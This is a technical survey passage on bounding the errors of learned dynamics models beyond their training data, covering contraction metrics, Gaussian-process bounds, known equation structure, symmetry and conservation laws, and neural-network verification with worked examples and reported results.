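### Contraction, and what happens outside the domain

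Most machines have fewer controls than state variables. A car, for example, can steer and accelerate but cannot move sideways. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, extended the approach to such machines with a contracting controller. This controller makes nearby trajectories of the learned model approach each other at an exponential rate λ, under a suitable measure of distance that they train a network to supply.

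The model's error pushes the real machine away from the plan while the controller pulls it back. The farther the machine strays, the farther it may be from the training data, and the larger the error may become. This feeds the deviation at a rate proportional to Lₑ, so the effective rate of contraction is

λ − Lₑ·√c,

where c compares the largest and smallest factors by which the new measure stretches squared distances. If the result is positive, the deviation stays within a tube of limited width around the plan, much as the rollout bound levels off when L is below 1. The controller's corrections can also move the machine's actions away from the training data, which adds a further term.

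The published constants give an effective rate of about 0.02 for a simulated rope with 22 state variables, and about −0.06, once the corrections are included, for a quadrotor with six state variables and two controls. Because the quadrotor's rate is negative, its guaranteed tube keeps widening, and the planned path has to reach the goal before the tube touches an obstacle or the edge of the domain.

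Chou and colleagues compared their planner with four variants, and counted the runs in which the machine left its supposedly guaranteed tube.

| Assumed model error | May the plan leave D? | Car, 50 runs | Quadrotor, 65 runs | Rope, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error | No | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error | No | 0, but no plan in 19 runs | No plan in any run | 6 |
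| Largest training error | Yes | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Lipschitz bound, with Lₑ estimated in D | Yes | 43 | 65 | 9 |

The first and last rows use the same formula and constant. They differ only in whether the plan may go where nobody has sampled the error, and failures rise from 0 in 125 runs to 117. Part of the difference may be due to the controller, since Chou and colleagues had also checked its contraction only inside D. But they attribute the failures mainly to model errors larger than the bound allowed.

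The trusted domain thus extends the guarantee from the training points to their surroundings, but only where someone has sampled the error. A test pair may be new to the network, but it still comes from a region with data. Conformal prediction has the same restriction. To extend the guarantee beyond the sampled regions, an engineer has to determine Lₑ from knowledge of the machine.

### Gaussian-process bounds

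A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and a measure of its uncertainty, appears to avoid this restriction because its error bound covers every input, including those far from the data. An engineer can use Gaussian processes as the simulator, with one for each state variable, or use them to model the error of a neural network.

The user first chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how closely the outputs at two inputs should be related. The usual kernels fall towards zero as the inputs move apart. After fitting, the model predicts μ(x) with standard deviation σ(x), where

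σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k_X(x)ᵀ(K + νI)⁻¹k_X(x).

Here k_X(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, K contains the kernel values among the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and ν is the assumed noise variance. The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it.

The error bound has the form

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) for every x at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

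The probability is over the measurement noise, with f fixed. The factor β is a number B plus a noise term. B must be at least the norm of f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions that the kernel defines.

This norm measures how complicated a function is relative to the kernel. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) writes f as a sum of basic components φ_j with coefficients w_j. The kernel assigns each component a weight κ_j, and the squared norm is the sum of w_j²/κ_j. Rapidly varying components have small weights, so even a modest amount of fine detail makes the norm large.

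Far from the data, every entry of k_X(x) approaches zero, so the prediction returns to the value it would have without data, usually zero, and σ(x) returns to √k(x, x). For example, if the pendulum model uses a common bell-shaped kernel with a length scale of 0.5 radians, the kernel's value between the upright position and the nearest recorded angle is less than one millionth of its maximum. Noisy measurements of small swings therefore leave the uncertainty at the upright position practically unchanged.

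The bound therefore levels off at β·√k(x, x) instead of growing with distance. But any function whose norm is at most B satisfies |f(x)| ≤ B·√k(x, x), even without measurements. Since β is at least B, the Gaussian-process bound far from the data is no tighter than this one, and it holds there only because the norm assumption covers those inputs too.

### The norm nobody knows

Engineers use these bounds in safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a machine by trial and error while avoiding settings that might damage it. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, tries a setting only if the lower bound on that setting's performance is above a safety threshold. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that, as far as they could tell, every implementation had replaced the theoretical β with a convenient choice, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4, so the guarantee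 no longer holds.

To measure the effect, they generated 100 random functions of known norm and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. The measurements covered the interval from 0 to 1, and the test covered −2 to 2. With β = 2, the true function left the supposed bounds somewhere in 27 per cent of cases on average, though the rate varied widely between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function.

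| Choice of β | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 2,862 |
| From the theory, with the true norm | 0 |
| From the theory, with an assumed norm of 2.5, below the true one | 1,338 |

According to the theory, there should be at most about 100 unsafe runs. The number stayed within that limit with the correct norm and exceeded it with the wrong one. In a real application, however, nobody knows the correct norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit on it. Several of the descriptions yield numerical estimates, but these are lower limits, and safety requires an upper one. Deliberately guessing high doesn't solve the problem, because the bounds may become so wide that the algorithm cannot establish any new setting as safe, and without a way to calculate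 the norm it is unclear how high the guess must be.

Later work on control has the same difficulty. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats that typical engineering knowledge does not yield a limit on the norm. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) says that finding a reliable and reasonably tight limit is an open problem, and assumes such a limit. *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (2026) accepts a cautious overestimate, which makes its error bounds looser.

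Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety on a Lipschitz constant L and a noise limit instead. Their algorithm tries a new setting only if the performance measured at an earlier setting, minus the noise limit and L times the distance between the two settings, is above the safety threshold. This lower bound is the lower envelope of Milanese and Novara. The Gaussian process still suggests which setting to try next, but a mistake in it can no longer make a trial unsafe. They argue that engineers can relate a limit on slope to what they know about a machine. They also warn against estimating L by experiment here, because the experiments would already have to be safe.

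### Estimating the norm from data

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) defend the Gaussian-process approach by estimating the norm as data arrive. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise but differ elsewhere. It calculates the norm of each function, discards a few of the largest norms and uses the largest remaining norm as B. With their settings, B is at least as large as the true norm with 90 per cent probability, a statement that holds with 99 per cent confidence.

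In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low only twice, but Tokmak and colleagues had built those functions from the same kind of random components as the algorithm's own random functions. The algorithm also tuned the balancing controller of a real inverted pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. The theorem assumes that the norm of the real function f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution, and Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to imposing a prior on f. The choice of random functions therefore determines how sharply f may vary where there are no measurements.

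*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) estimates the norm from samples using superconvergence, the unusually fast improvement of a kernel approximation when the function is smoother than the kernel requires. This replaces the known norm with an assumption of extra smoothness, which someone still has to justify for the real system.

Tokmak and colleagues also give a reason to expect smoothness to fail just where the data stop. If a system multiplies its state by a number a at every step, the state shrinks towards zero when a = 0.9999 but grows without limit when a = 1.0001, so a tiny change in the setting produces a very large change in the outcome. They therefore estimate separate norms for small neighbourhoods of the tested settings, where the function is likely to be smoother than across the whole range. This lets the algorithm explore more freely, but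 a norm estimated in a safe neighbourhood gives no bound outside it.

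## Bounds from known structure: equations of known form, symmetry and conservation

A smoothness bound weakens with distance from the training data because it allows any behavior within a slope limit. Knowing the system's structure can rule out much more. For example, if gravity's pull on a pendulum is known to be proportional to sin θ, only one coefficient is missing, and measuring it in small swings determines the pull at every angle, including the upright position.

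### When one trajectory determines the whole system

Göring and colleagues, whose impossibility theorem covers systems of unrestricted form, also proved a positive result for systems of known form. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that each component of the vector field is a weighted sum of known functions,

f_j(x) = c_{1,j}ψ₁(x) + … + c_{m,j}ψ_m(x).

The functions ψ form a library, such as x, y, x², xy and x³, and only the coefficients c are unknown. SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) is a standard method for finding c. It estimates the rates of change along a recorded trajectory and searches for a small set of library terms that reproduces those rates.

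The library must contain every term of the true system. The data must also include a trajectory along which no weighted sum of the library functions stays at zero throughout, unless all the weights are zero. The problem is then strictly learnable, so a perfect fit on the training basins is also correct in every basin without data.

To see why, suppose that two sets of coefficients, c and c′, both reproduce the rates of change along the trajectory x(t). For each component, subtracting one sum from the other gives

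(c₁ − c′₁)ψ₁(x(t)) + … + (c_m − c′_m)ψ_m(x(t)) = 0 at every time t.

The condition on the trajectory then forces every difference c_i − c′_i to be zero, so any two systems in this class that fit the data also behave identically elsewhere.

An engineer can check a trajectory by building a matrix in which each row holds the values of the library functions at one recorded state. The condition holds if the columns are linearly independent. A trajectory on the circle x² + y² = 1 fails, because adding a multiple of x² + y² − 1 to the equations changes the motion everywhere except on the circle. Göring and colleagues tried SINDy on a system with two cycles, one of which satisfies such an equation. SINDy recovered the whole system from a trajectory on the other cycle, but it produced the wrong equations from a trajectory on the degenerate one, even though the library was correct. In some systems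 every trajectory is degenerate, as with a frictionless mass on a spring, where constant energy gives an equation in x² and y². A smaller library can sometimes restore a unique answer.

A missing term is more serious. Given powers up to the third, SINDy recovered both resting points of the Duffing oscillator from data in one basin. Without the cubic term, the recovered system was correct only locally. A short calculation shows how large the error can become. Let u be the displacement from the resting point at x = 3.16. The term x − 0.1x³ in the equation for dy/dt then equals

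−2u − 0.95u² − 0.1u³.

A library with no terms above squares can match the first two parts, and the third is negligible near the resting point. At the other resting point, u = −6.32, the true value is 0 but the quadratic gives about −25, so the model would push the state away from where the real system stays at rest.

Göring and colleagues note that a poor fit on the training data strongly suggests that the library is missing terms, but it can still be missing terms when the fit is good. The pendulum's hidden spring, for example, has no effect on small swings. They also warn against just enlarging the library, because too many terms leave the coefficients undetermined.

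Measurement error can have the same effect even when the theorem's conditions hold. Suppose the pendulum's library contains both θ and sin θ. Within 0.5 radians of hanging straight down, −9.81 sin θ and −9.5θ differ by at most about 0.05 radians per second squared. A systematic measurement error of that size could hide the difference, although the two formulas differ by about 30 radians per second squared at the top.

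### Predicting across a tipping point

Known form can also help when the law of the system changes. Many equations contain a control parameter p, such as the strength of heating in a model of convection. At a tipping point, a small change in p replaces one kind of long-term behaviour with another, for instance rest with chaos. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, analyse networks that learn from several values of p and then predict the behaviour at values outside that range. They assume that the parameter enters the true equations in a simple way,

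dx/dt = f₀(x) + p·f₁(x).

Each system's network has weights W₀ + ℓW₁, where W₀ and W₁ are the same for all systems and ℓ is a number learned for each one. Trede and colleagues find three shortcomings in this design.

One problem is that ℓ can affect too many weights. In the Lorenz-63 model of convection, the heating parameter ρ changes only one entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of each variable's rate of change with respect to every variable. In the network, ℓ can change every entry. The training data don't determine the extra changes, and the resulting error in the Jacobian can grow in proportion to p outside the training range. To limit the extra changes, Trede and colleagues penalise nonzero entries in W₁ and restrict its rank.

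The same ℓ controls both where a resting point lies and how fast nearby states approach or leave it. In Lorenz-63, one Jacobian entry grows in proportion to ρ, while the resting points move outwards roughly with its square root. Theorem 1 of the paper proves that the standard design cannot match two such growth rates indefinitely. If its Jacobian grows correctly, its resting point moves at most logarithmically. Feature splitting fixes this by using one ℓ for the weights that affect the Jacobian and another for those that only shift the vector field.

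The remaining problem affects networks that predict in time steps. Over a step of length Δt, the exact solution contains a term in p²Δt² even if the differential equation contains only p, and the network has no corresponding term. Trede and colleagues offer no remedy but derive a range of ℓ in which the missing term should stay below a tolerance ε:

½‖(J₀ − I + ℓJ₁)²‖ ≤ ε,

where J₀ + ℓJ₁ is the network's Jacobian for one step and I is the identity matrix. If J₀ − I + ℓJ₁ is 0.1 times the identity, for example, the missing term has size 0.005. They call this a bound on the reliable extrapolation range. But it covers only the leading part of one source of error, and it assumes that the network has learned the rest of the Jacobian correctly, so it does not bound the prediction error.

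In the Lorenz-63 test, the networks were trained on 16 values of ρ between 5 and 22.5, where the system always comes to rest. It becomes chaotic at about ρ = 24. At ρ = 29, a recurrent network with the restrictions on W₁ produced chaotic motion, while one without them settled at a resting point. In the other test, on the Selkov model of sugar metabolism, the networks were again trained only on systems that come to rest. With feature splitting, the best runs predicted the start of a repeating cycle and, further from the training data, its disappearance. The median error over ten runs was also lower than without splitting. However, splitting alone did not prevent failure on Lorenz-63, and the restrictions on W₁ did not consistently improve results on Selkov.

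The theorems therefore prove why the older networks fail, but the success of the new ones has only been observed in two simulated systems with two or three variables. That success also depends on extrapolating ℓ to new values of p, which Trede and colleagues do by fitting a power law or a parabola to the values of ℓ learned in training.

### Equal errors in transformed situations

Symmetry gives a proven guarantee outside the training data. Suppose a robot pushes a block across a level table. Turning the scene and the push by 90 degrees also turns the result by 90 degrees. A network is called equivariant if turning its inputs turns its prediction in the same way. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) proves that an equivariant network has exactly the same rollout error in the turned scene as in the original, even if no training example had that orientation.

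A world model here has an encoder E, which converts a state x into a list of numbers E(x), the latent state, and a predictor f, which maps a latent state z and an action a to the next latent state. The true dynamics are Φ. A transformation g changes a state x into g·x, an action a into σ(g)a, and a latent state z into ρ(g)z, where ρ(g) is a matrix.

| Assumption | Equation | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
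| A1 | E(g·x) = ρ(g)E(x) | The encoder |
| A2 | f(ρ(g)z, σ(g)a) = ρ(g)f(z, a) | The predictor |
| A3 | Φ(g·x, σ(g)a) = g·Φ(x, a) | The real system |
| A4 | ρ(g) is orthogonal, so it preserves lengths | The latent space, in which the error is measured |

Let x_T be the state that the real system reaches after T steps, and let f^T(E(x)) be the prediction for it under the same actions. The rollout error is ‖f^T(E(x)) − E(x_T)‖. The proof compares it with the error from the transformed start g·x under the transformed actions:

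1. By A1, the new rollout starts at ρ(g)E(x). Applying A2 at every step shows that it ends at ρ(g)f^T(E(x)).
2. By A3, the real system ends at g·x_T, whose latent state is ρ(g)E(x_T) by A1.
3. The difference between prediction and outcome is therefore ρ(g)[f^T(E(x)) − E(x_T)]. By A4, it has the same length as the vector in brackets, which is the original error.

The result holds for any number of steps, however far g·x is from the training data. It also holds for combinations of transformations, because if two transformations each satisfy the four equations, so does their combination. Checking k basic transformations therefore covers every sequence built from them.

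A1, A2 and A4 are properties of the network, so an engineer can build them in or check them without new recordings. A3 is a claim about the world, which a magnet under one side of the table would violate. Recordings from the other side would not show the magnet.

The theorem also proves that the errors are equal without limiting their size. An engineer still has to measure the error at x, and the measurement carries over only to transformed copies of x. For example, a pendulum behaves the same way when left and right are exchanged, so an equivariant model of it has the same error at −0.4 radians as at 0.4. That symmetry doesn't extend the measurement to the upright position, because reflecting a small swing gives another small swing.

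Wang also proves a converse, Lemma 2. If a predictor's one-step error is equal across transformed copies for every possible system with the symmetry, the predictor must be equivariant. Take a latent state z that only the identity transformation leaves unchanged. For any point q, there is a symmetric system that sends z to q and ρ(g)z to ρ(g)q. Equal errors then require

‖f(z) − q‖ = ‖f(ρ(g)z) − ρ(g)q‖.

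Choosing q = f(z) makes the left side zero, so f(ρ(g)z) = ρ(g)f(z).

The lemma allows an ordinary network to have equal errors on a particular system. In a simulated block-pushing task, Wang trained an ordinary network on rotated copies of the data. Its average error at orientations outside the original data was 0.93 to 1.02 times its error at orientations inside. Testing was needed to establish this near-equality, whereas the theorem guarantees exact equality in advance.

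### When the symmetry is only approximate

A network may satisfy A1 and A2 only approximately. Let ζ₀ be the defect at the start, ‖E(g·x) − ρ(g)E(x)‖, and let ζ be the most that the predictor's own defect adds in one step. Wang's Theorem B separates the latent motion into directions, each with its own Lyapunov exponent λ. Along one direction, and up to a constant factor, the rollout errors at x and g·x differ by at most

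ζ₀e^{λT} + ζ(1 + e^λ + … + e^{λ(T−1)}).

This resembles the rollout bound based on the Lipschitz constant, with e^λ in place of L. However, it bounds the difference between two errors, and both errors can be large.

| Direction | Effect of a defect ζ at every step | Example with ζ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding, λ > 0 | Grows exponentially | Reaches 10⁻² after about 13 steps if e^λ = 2 |
| Neutral, λ = 0 | Grows to Tζ | Reaches 10⁻² after 10,000 steps |
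| Contracting, λ < 0 | Never exceeds ζ/(1 − e^λ) | Stays below 4 × 10⁻⁶ if e^λ = 0.75 |

In an expanding direction, a starting defect ζ₀ that grows exponentially at rate λ reaches a tolerance τ after a time ln(τ/ζ₀)/λ. For a defect of 10⁻⁶, a tolerance of 10⁻² and a rate of 0.9 per time unit, close to that of the chaotic Lorenz-63 system, this is about 10 time units. Wang constructs an example in which the defect grows at exactly this rate, so the size of the defect alone cannot guarantee a longer time.

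The horizon is less secure than the equality under exact symmetry, because its derivation treats the dynamics as linear around the rollout and uses an average rate, λ, that parts of the trajectory can exceed. Theorem B′ replaces this average with an upper limit, Λ, on how much one step of the network can stretch a small displacement, under a measure of length that can vary from place to place. This gives a safe horizon for small perturbations of the network's rollout.

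The upper limit on the exponent was 1.17 to 1.26 times the true value for learned models of the cat map, an artificial system that stretches every region in the same way. It was about three times too high for the Hénon map, whose stretching varies, and the method gave no usable limit for Lorenz-63 or the 40-variable Lorenz-96 system. Even where the method works, Theorem B′ only limits how far two rollouts of the network can separate, and the network may still predict the real system incorrectly.

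### Tests of the symmetry guarantee

Wang's simplest test has six variables and 64 actions, each of which flips the signs of a different subset of the variables. An equivariant network trained on the six actions that flip one sign and the one that flips none predicted the results of all 64 to within rounding error. An ordinary network trained on the same seven actions had a relative squared error of 0.59 when all six signs flipped. The equivariant network handled each variable separately, as the system does, so the test confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about harder learning problems.

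In the more demanding block-pushing task, the training scenes lay within 50 degrees of one orientation. Over ten-step rollouts in other orientations, ordinary networks of several sizes had 2.1 to 3.9 times the equivariant network's error. Wang created these other orientations by rotating recorded test cases, which tests the network but assumes that the physics is symmetric. In a further experiment, the resulting controllers ran in the simulator at each orientation, away from the walls, and the equivariant controller's error in the block's final angle again stayed the same.

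Errors that were equal across orientations were not always small. On rotating three-dimensional point clouds, the equivariant network's relative error was between 0.55 and 0.58 in every orientation. A larger ordinary network had errors of 0.19 to 0.27 in the training orientation and 0.43 to 1.09 in others, so neither network was clearly more accurate outside the training orientation. With rendered images of the block-pushing task, the guarantee covered only quarter turns, because other rotations require interpolation between pixels. The errors were equal, but neither the equivariant networks nor the ordinary one predicted the latent state better than using its average value.

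Building the wrong symmetry into a network can also make it less accurate. Wang made a planar system gradually less symmetric and found that the equivariant network's error outside the training orientations rose smoothly. The ordinary network was more accurate once the measured asymmetry passed a threshold, which varied between about 0.01 and 0.06 across runs.

Symmetry also helped a network learn how fast errors grow. Lorenz-96 is a simplified weather system, here with 40 variables in a ring that all obey the same law. Its 40 Lyapunov exponents are the average rates at which small errors grow or shrink. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, recovered the exponents with an R² of 0.98 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. A dense network, in which every variable can affect every other, had an R² below zero, which is worse than guessing the average exponent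 for all of them. Its largest exponent was about three times too high, although its one-step predictions were good. With 28 variables or fewer, both networks did well. The convolutional network also assumes that each variable depends only on nearby ones, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from symmetry alone.

Wang then used the largest exponent to decide when a forecaster should take a new measurement. The forecaster and the number of measurements were the same in both conditions. The forecast error exceeded its limit in a median of 10 per cent of steps with the convolutional network's exponent, compared with 63 per cent with the dense network's. The dense network's exponent was too large, so the forecaster took measurements at short intervals and ran out early. Correcting the dense network's horizon with calibration data removed most of the difference, so the benefit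 of structure here was to make that extra data unnecessary.

Even with the better schedule, the error exceeded its limit in one step out of ten, so the horizon is an estimate rather than a guarantee. At strict tolerances, the estimate can be far too long. In a related test with 16 variables and a tolerance of 0.01, forecasts stayed accurate for only about a twentieth of the predicted time.

Public world models generally lack the exact symmetries that the theorem requires. For these models, Wang calculates an exponent from the network and uses it to get a candidate horizon, which must be checked against real outcomes. Of 84 released versions of TD-MPC2, a world model for simulated robots, 42 yielded no horizon. The candidate was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured horizon for only 11 of the other 42. For V-JEPA 2-AC, Meta's model that predicts features of robot video, the candidate was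 about nine steps, but the error on real robot recordings already exceeded the tolerance after one step. The exponent describes how an existing error grows, so it can't be used to determine the initial error.

### What conservation laws add

Some quantities keep the same value as a system evolves, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum. For these, Wang's Proposition 5 limits the error directly. Let Q be the conserved quantity, and let η be the largest change in Q that one step of the model can cause anywhere in a region that neither the model nor the real system leaves. The real system keeps Q at its starting value, and the model changes it by at most η per step. After T steps, the two values of Q therefore differ by at most

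Tη.

If a model changes a conserved quantity Q by at most η per step, the errors in Q add up instead of multiplying, even if the system is chaotic. With η = 10⁻⁶, the error in Q is at most 0.01 after 10,000 steps. A model that conserves Q exactly has no error in Q after any number of steps.

The bound applies only to Q, but it can still restrict the whole state. A frictionless pendulum on a one-metre rod, released from rest at 0.5 radians, has an energy of about 1.2 joules per kilogram above its lowest point, and it would need 19.6 to reach the top. If a model starts in the same state and conserves this energy exactly, both the real and the predicted angle stay between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, so the error in the angle never exceeds 1 radian. The error can come close to that limit, because the predicted pendulum may be at one end of its swing while the real one is at the other.

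A conservation law can also expose an error where there are no data. The pendulum model that learned a straight line predicts that a pendulum at rest in the upright position will gain 0.31 radians per second in one step. This adds about 0.05 joules per kilogram of kinetic energy with almost no change in height. An engineer who knows the energy formula can detect the mistake without recording a pendulum at the top.

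The energy formula has to include every form of energy. The usual formula would omit energy stored in a hidden spring, and friction would remove energy from the real system. In mechanical systems without friction, a continuous symmetry can give a conserved quantity through Noether's theorem, as rotational symmetry does for angular momentum. A learned model doesn't automatically conserve the same quantity, so Wang measures the model's defect.

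η depends only on the network and the formula for Q, so calculating it, unlike the one-step error ε, requires no observations of the real system. But η is a maximum over a whole region, and testing sample states can miss the worst one, so a guaranteed value requires a proof about the network's output for every state in the region.

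## Computer proofs about the trained network

A verifier is a program that proves statements about a network's output for every input in a chosen region. It needs only the weights and the region, so it can cover states far from any training data.

### Passing a range through the layers

Most verifiers use bound propagation. They start with a range for each input and calculate, layer by layer, ranges that must contain every neuron's output. A network with one input x and two neurons is small enough to do by hand. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

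h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = h₁ − h₂.

Let x range from −2 to 2. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, tracks the range of each quantity separately. Since x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, h₁ lies between 0 and 3. Similarly, h₂ lies between 0 and 2. The difference y therefore lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 3 − 0 = 3.

These bounds are valid but loose, because y always stays between 0 and 1. For y to reach 3, x would have to be 2 in the first neuron and at most 0 in the second. Interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons receive the same x.

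Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which preserves this connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines. If a neuron's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line may have any slope from 0 to 1, and here it is 1. For the two neurons, this gives

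x + 1 ≤ h₁ ≤ 0.75(x + 2) and x ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.5(x + 2).

An upper bound on y uses the upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂, because h₂ is subtracted. This gives y ≤ 1.5 − 0.25x, which is at most 2. The opposite choice gives y ≥ 0.5x, which is at least −1. In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with a line until only a linear function of the inputs remains. A simple formula gives the largest and smallest values of that function.

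To see the effect of depth, feed y into another copy of the same two neurons, and repeat.

| Copies | True output | Interval arithmetic | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −2 to 3 | −1 to 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 to 4 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 to 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | −11 to 12 | 1 |

Each copy widens the interval by 2, because interval arithmetic again ignores how the neurons' values are related. CROWN's bounds become exact at the third copy, where they show that neither neuron ever receives a negative input. The bounds are rarely exact for large networks, and they usually loosen with depth too, though more slowly than those from interval arithmetic. They are also quick to compute. Zhang and colleagues needed about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

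### The cost of an exact answer

Splitting the region makes the bounds tighter. In the example, the neurons switch on at x = −1 and x = 0. Cutting the range at these two points leaves three pieces on which the network is linear, and together they give the true range of 0 to 1. Branch-and-bound automates this. It discards every piece whose bounds already prove the claim and splits the others, either by cutting the input range or by treating a neuron's on and off cases separately.

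A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. According to Zhang and colleagues, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Many practical cases are much easier. The 2017 verifier Reluplex could take several hours on a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 verification problems on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

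### Proofs about a model and proofs about the world

For the earlier pendulum model that learned a straight line, a verifier can prove that the predicted change in angular velocity from gravity in one step is at most 0.31 radians per second at every angle up to π. The proof is correct and covers the upright position, which the training data did not. But it uses only the network's weights, so it does not show that the true change there is zero.

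If an engineer adds the formula −9.81 sin θ, a computer can bound the difference between the network and the formula at every angle. The result, again 0.31, is now a bound on the model's error. The bound depends on the formula being correct, so a hidden spring would still make it false.

In one of the competition's tests, the task is to prove that a controller stabilises a quadrotor, but the quadrotor's dynamics are a small network trained to approximate the real equations. Two tools settled all 80 questions. Their proofs apply to the network, though they are easily confused with proofs about the equations. Extending them to the equations would require a bound on the network's approximation error.

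### Certifying a network against known equations

Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, compute such a bound. Given a known vector field f and a network N, they prove that

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in a region,

where the norm is the largest error in any component. Every trajectory of the real system in that region then also satisfies

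dx/dt = N(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

An engineer can therefore analyse the network instead of the equations and treat its error as a bounded disturbance d. If N predicts the next state rather than a rate of change, the engineer can put ε directly into the rollout formula, as long as the rollout stays in the region.

Standard verifiers cannot handle an arbitrary nonlinear f, so Mathiesen and colleagues replace it with first-order models. They divide the region into boxes. In a box with centre c,

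f(x) = f(c) + J(c)(x − c) + r,

where J(c) is the Jacobian of f at c. The remainder r lies in a range that follows from a limit on the second derivatives. For the pendulum's gravity term, r is at most ½ × 9.81 × 0.1² ≈ 0.049 within 0.1 radians of the centre. Halving the box reduces this to about 0.012.

The procedure for each box is as follows:

1. Calculate the range of r. If it is wider than ε, split the box in two.
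2. Otherwise, ask the verifier whether the network can differ from the linear model, with the worst possible r, by ε or more. If it cannot, the box is certified.
3. If it can, evaluate the true f at the point the verifier found. An actual error above ε is a counterexample. Otherwise the linear model was too crude, and the box is split.

The procedure checks each output separately and tends to split along the inputs that cause the most error in the linear model. An output that depends linearly on the inputs may need no splitting.

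Mathiesen and colleagues tested ten systems with one to seven inputs, using networks with three layers of 64 neurons. They certified the whole region for each system in less than 95 seconds on a desktop processor. An earlier method based on the solver dReal exceeded its one-hour limit on eight of the ten.

| System | Inputs | Region | Certified ε | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.1 to 10 | 0.007 | 0.6 s |
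| Jet engine | 2 | −1 to 1 | 0.012 | 19 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | −3 to 3 | 0.25 | 49 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | −1 to 1 | 0.06 | 69 s |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | Not stated | Not stated | 95 s |

The spacecraft's run time is hard to interpret without its ε, because a looser bound is easier to prove.

For the water tank, a certificate can bound the network's error over a rollout of any length. The tank's level x follows dx/dt = 1.5 − √x, so the gap between two levels in the region shrinks at a rate of at least 1/(2√10) ≈ 0.158 times its size. The network's error widens the gap at a rate of at most 0.007. If the network and the tank start at the same level, their levels therefore never differ by more than 0.007/0.158 ≈ 0.044. Both levels stay in the region because they rise at its lower end and fall at its upper end.

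Mathiesen and colleagues drew the training points for these ten systems from the same region that they certified, so the certificates bound the error between samples but not outside the sampled region. The method would also work in a region without training data, as long as the equations hold there, but it would give a larger ε or find counterexamples.

In another test, a network learned from recorded trajectories to predict 50 steps of a two-variable system at once. Its mean squared error on held-out data was 0.002. Using the exact solution of the equations, the procedure certified an error of at most 0.1 on 99.03 per cent of the region. It also found two starting states, near a corner of the region, where the error exceeded 0.1. An engineer could avoid using the simulator in the uncertified part.

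In the largest test by Mathiesen and colleagues, the reference was a network with 4.2 million parameters, trained on trajectories of the chaotic Lorenz system. They trained a network with 67,000 parameters to imitate it. Checking the pair for ε = 0.6 took 89 hours and used about 3.5 million boxes. Such a certificate bounds how much compression changed the predictions, but it does not bound either network's error relative to the Lorenz equations.

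### Valid proofs from mistaken rules

In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how often statements proved about a learned model are also true of the world it describes. In their system, a language model plays an unfamiliar computer game, writes the rules it infers as code, and proves statements about them in Lean, a language that checks every step of a proof. The learned model is this set of rules instead of a neural network, but proofs about it depend on the rules just as proofs about a neural network depend on the network.

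In the test game, a block must reach an exit before its budget runs out. Pan and colleagues set the budget on two levels one unit below the minimum needed to win. They knew these minimums, 19 and 36, from an exhaustive search of the game program. The system played each level in three separate runs, and all six runs produced Lean-checked proofs that the level could not be won within the budget.

Each run also reported the lowest cost at which its rules allowed a win. Four of the six figures were right. The other two were 20 instead of 19 and 47 instead of 36, because the learned rules excluded moves that the lowest-cost routes use. In one run, the rules omitted that a block growing over fuel collects it, which refunds ten units. In the other, the system had seen a shot fail and inferred that shots had a limited range, when terrain had blocked it. The proof behind the figure of 20 rules out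 a win that is possible in the actual game with a budget of 19.

Pan and colleagues then told the system only that a cheaper win existed. Within four more attempts, both runs found the faulty rule and proved the correct minimum. (One reported 37 instead of 36 because it charged for the final move, which is free.)

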